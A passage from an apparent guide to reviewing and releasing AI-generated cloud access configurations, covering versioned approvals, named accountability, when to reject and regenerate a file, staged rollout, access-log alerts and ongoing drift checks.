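Approved by:   M. Lindqvist, 7 October 2026
Review again:  7 January 2027
```

The version identifier matters because an assistant can rewrite a file in seconds, and the approval covers only the identified version. Any later edit needs a new approval. Code-hosting services such as GitHub can cancel an approval automatically when someone changes the code. If something goes wrong, an investigator can start with the items on the "Not checked" line.

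An assistant can't answer for a mistake, so the record has to name people who can. Osei answers for submitting the file and must be able to explain every line. The finance manager answers for the requirement, and Lindqvist answers for checking the file against it. Osei shouldn't also approve the file, because someone who misunderstood the requirement when writing the prompt will probably misunderstand it again during the review. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 29.3% of respondents gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-authored change, about twice the share for human-authored changes.

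### When to reject and start again

A reviewer who finds a small, isolated fault can ask for a correction. They should reject the file if they can't list the access it grants even after following its references, because they can't compare unknown access with the requirement. They should also reject it if the assistant misunderstood the requirement as a whole, or if each repair creates another problem.

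In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) had four Claude models write Python programs and then repair them using detailed security findings. Depending on the model and the information supplied, 15% to 22% of the repairs introduced at least one new kind of scanner finding. Even with the best combination, about a quarter of the repaired programs still had findings. The study didn't cover configurations, but if 15% of repairs to the 32 faulty changes in the calculation above added a new fault, the team would have about 5 more faults to find.

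Rejecting generated work causes less delay than rejecting a colleague's, because the assistant can produce another version in minutes. The reviewer should first add any missing details to the requirement and clarify anything ambiguous, then start a new conversation without the failed file. The new version needs a full review, since it may contain different mistakes. If the new version fails for the same reason, an engineer should write the file or reduce the task to using an approved module.

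### Limiting the damage after release

In a staged release, a change reaches a small part of the system first. With ordinary software, the team then waits to see whether users report problems. Users rarely report having too much access, so a first stage without complaints shows only that the intended use works. The team should start where a mistake would do little harm, such as a bucket without sensitive data. It must repeat the negative tests at each stage before moving on, because the next bucket may have a different policy.

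Access logs can reveal mistakes that the tests missed by showing successful requests that the requirement forbids, such as an accountant's role opening a file in `payroll`. A team can use the requirement's list of refusals to set up automatic alerts for these requests. It first has to enable logging for reads of individual S3 files, which AWS's standard activity log doesn't record by default.

Excess access doesn't appear in a log until someone uses it. AWS can report permissions that a role hasn't used for a chosen period, and the owner can then remove them. Some legitimate work happens only once a year, so the owner should check what each permission is for before deleting it. The owner doesn't need a reminder to remove temporary access if the policy includes an end date, after which AWS stops allowing it.

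Some checks have to continue for as long as the configuration is in use, because an engineer may open a port in the console or a colleague may add an Allow statement in another file. Running the deployment preview on a schedule reveals differences between the Terraform files and the resources they manage. Repeating the scans, negative tests and policy proofs catches changes elsewhere that affect the same access.

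If a log shows that a forbidden request succeeded, the team should first block the access and then find out what the caller read or changed. The team should then add the request to the negative tests, and add the fault that allowed it to the next set of planted faults.
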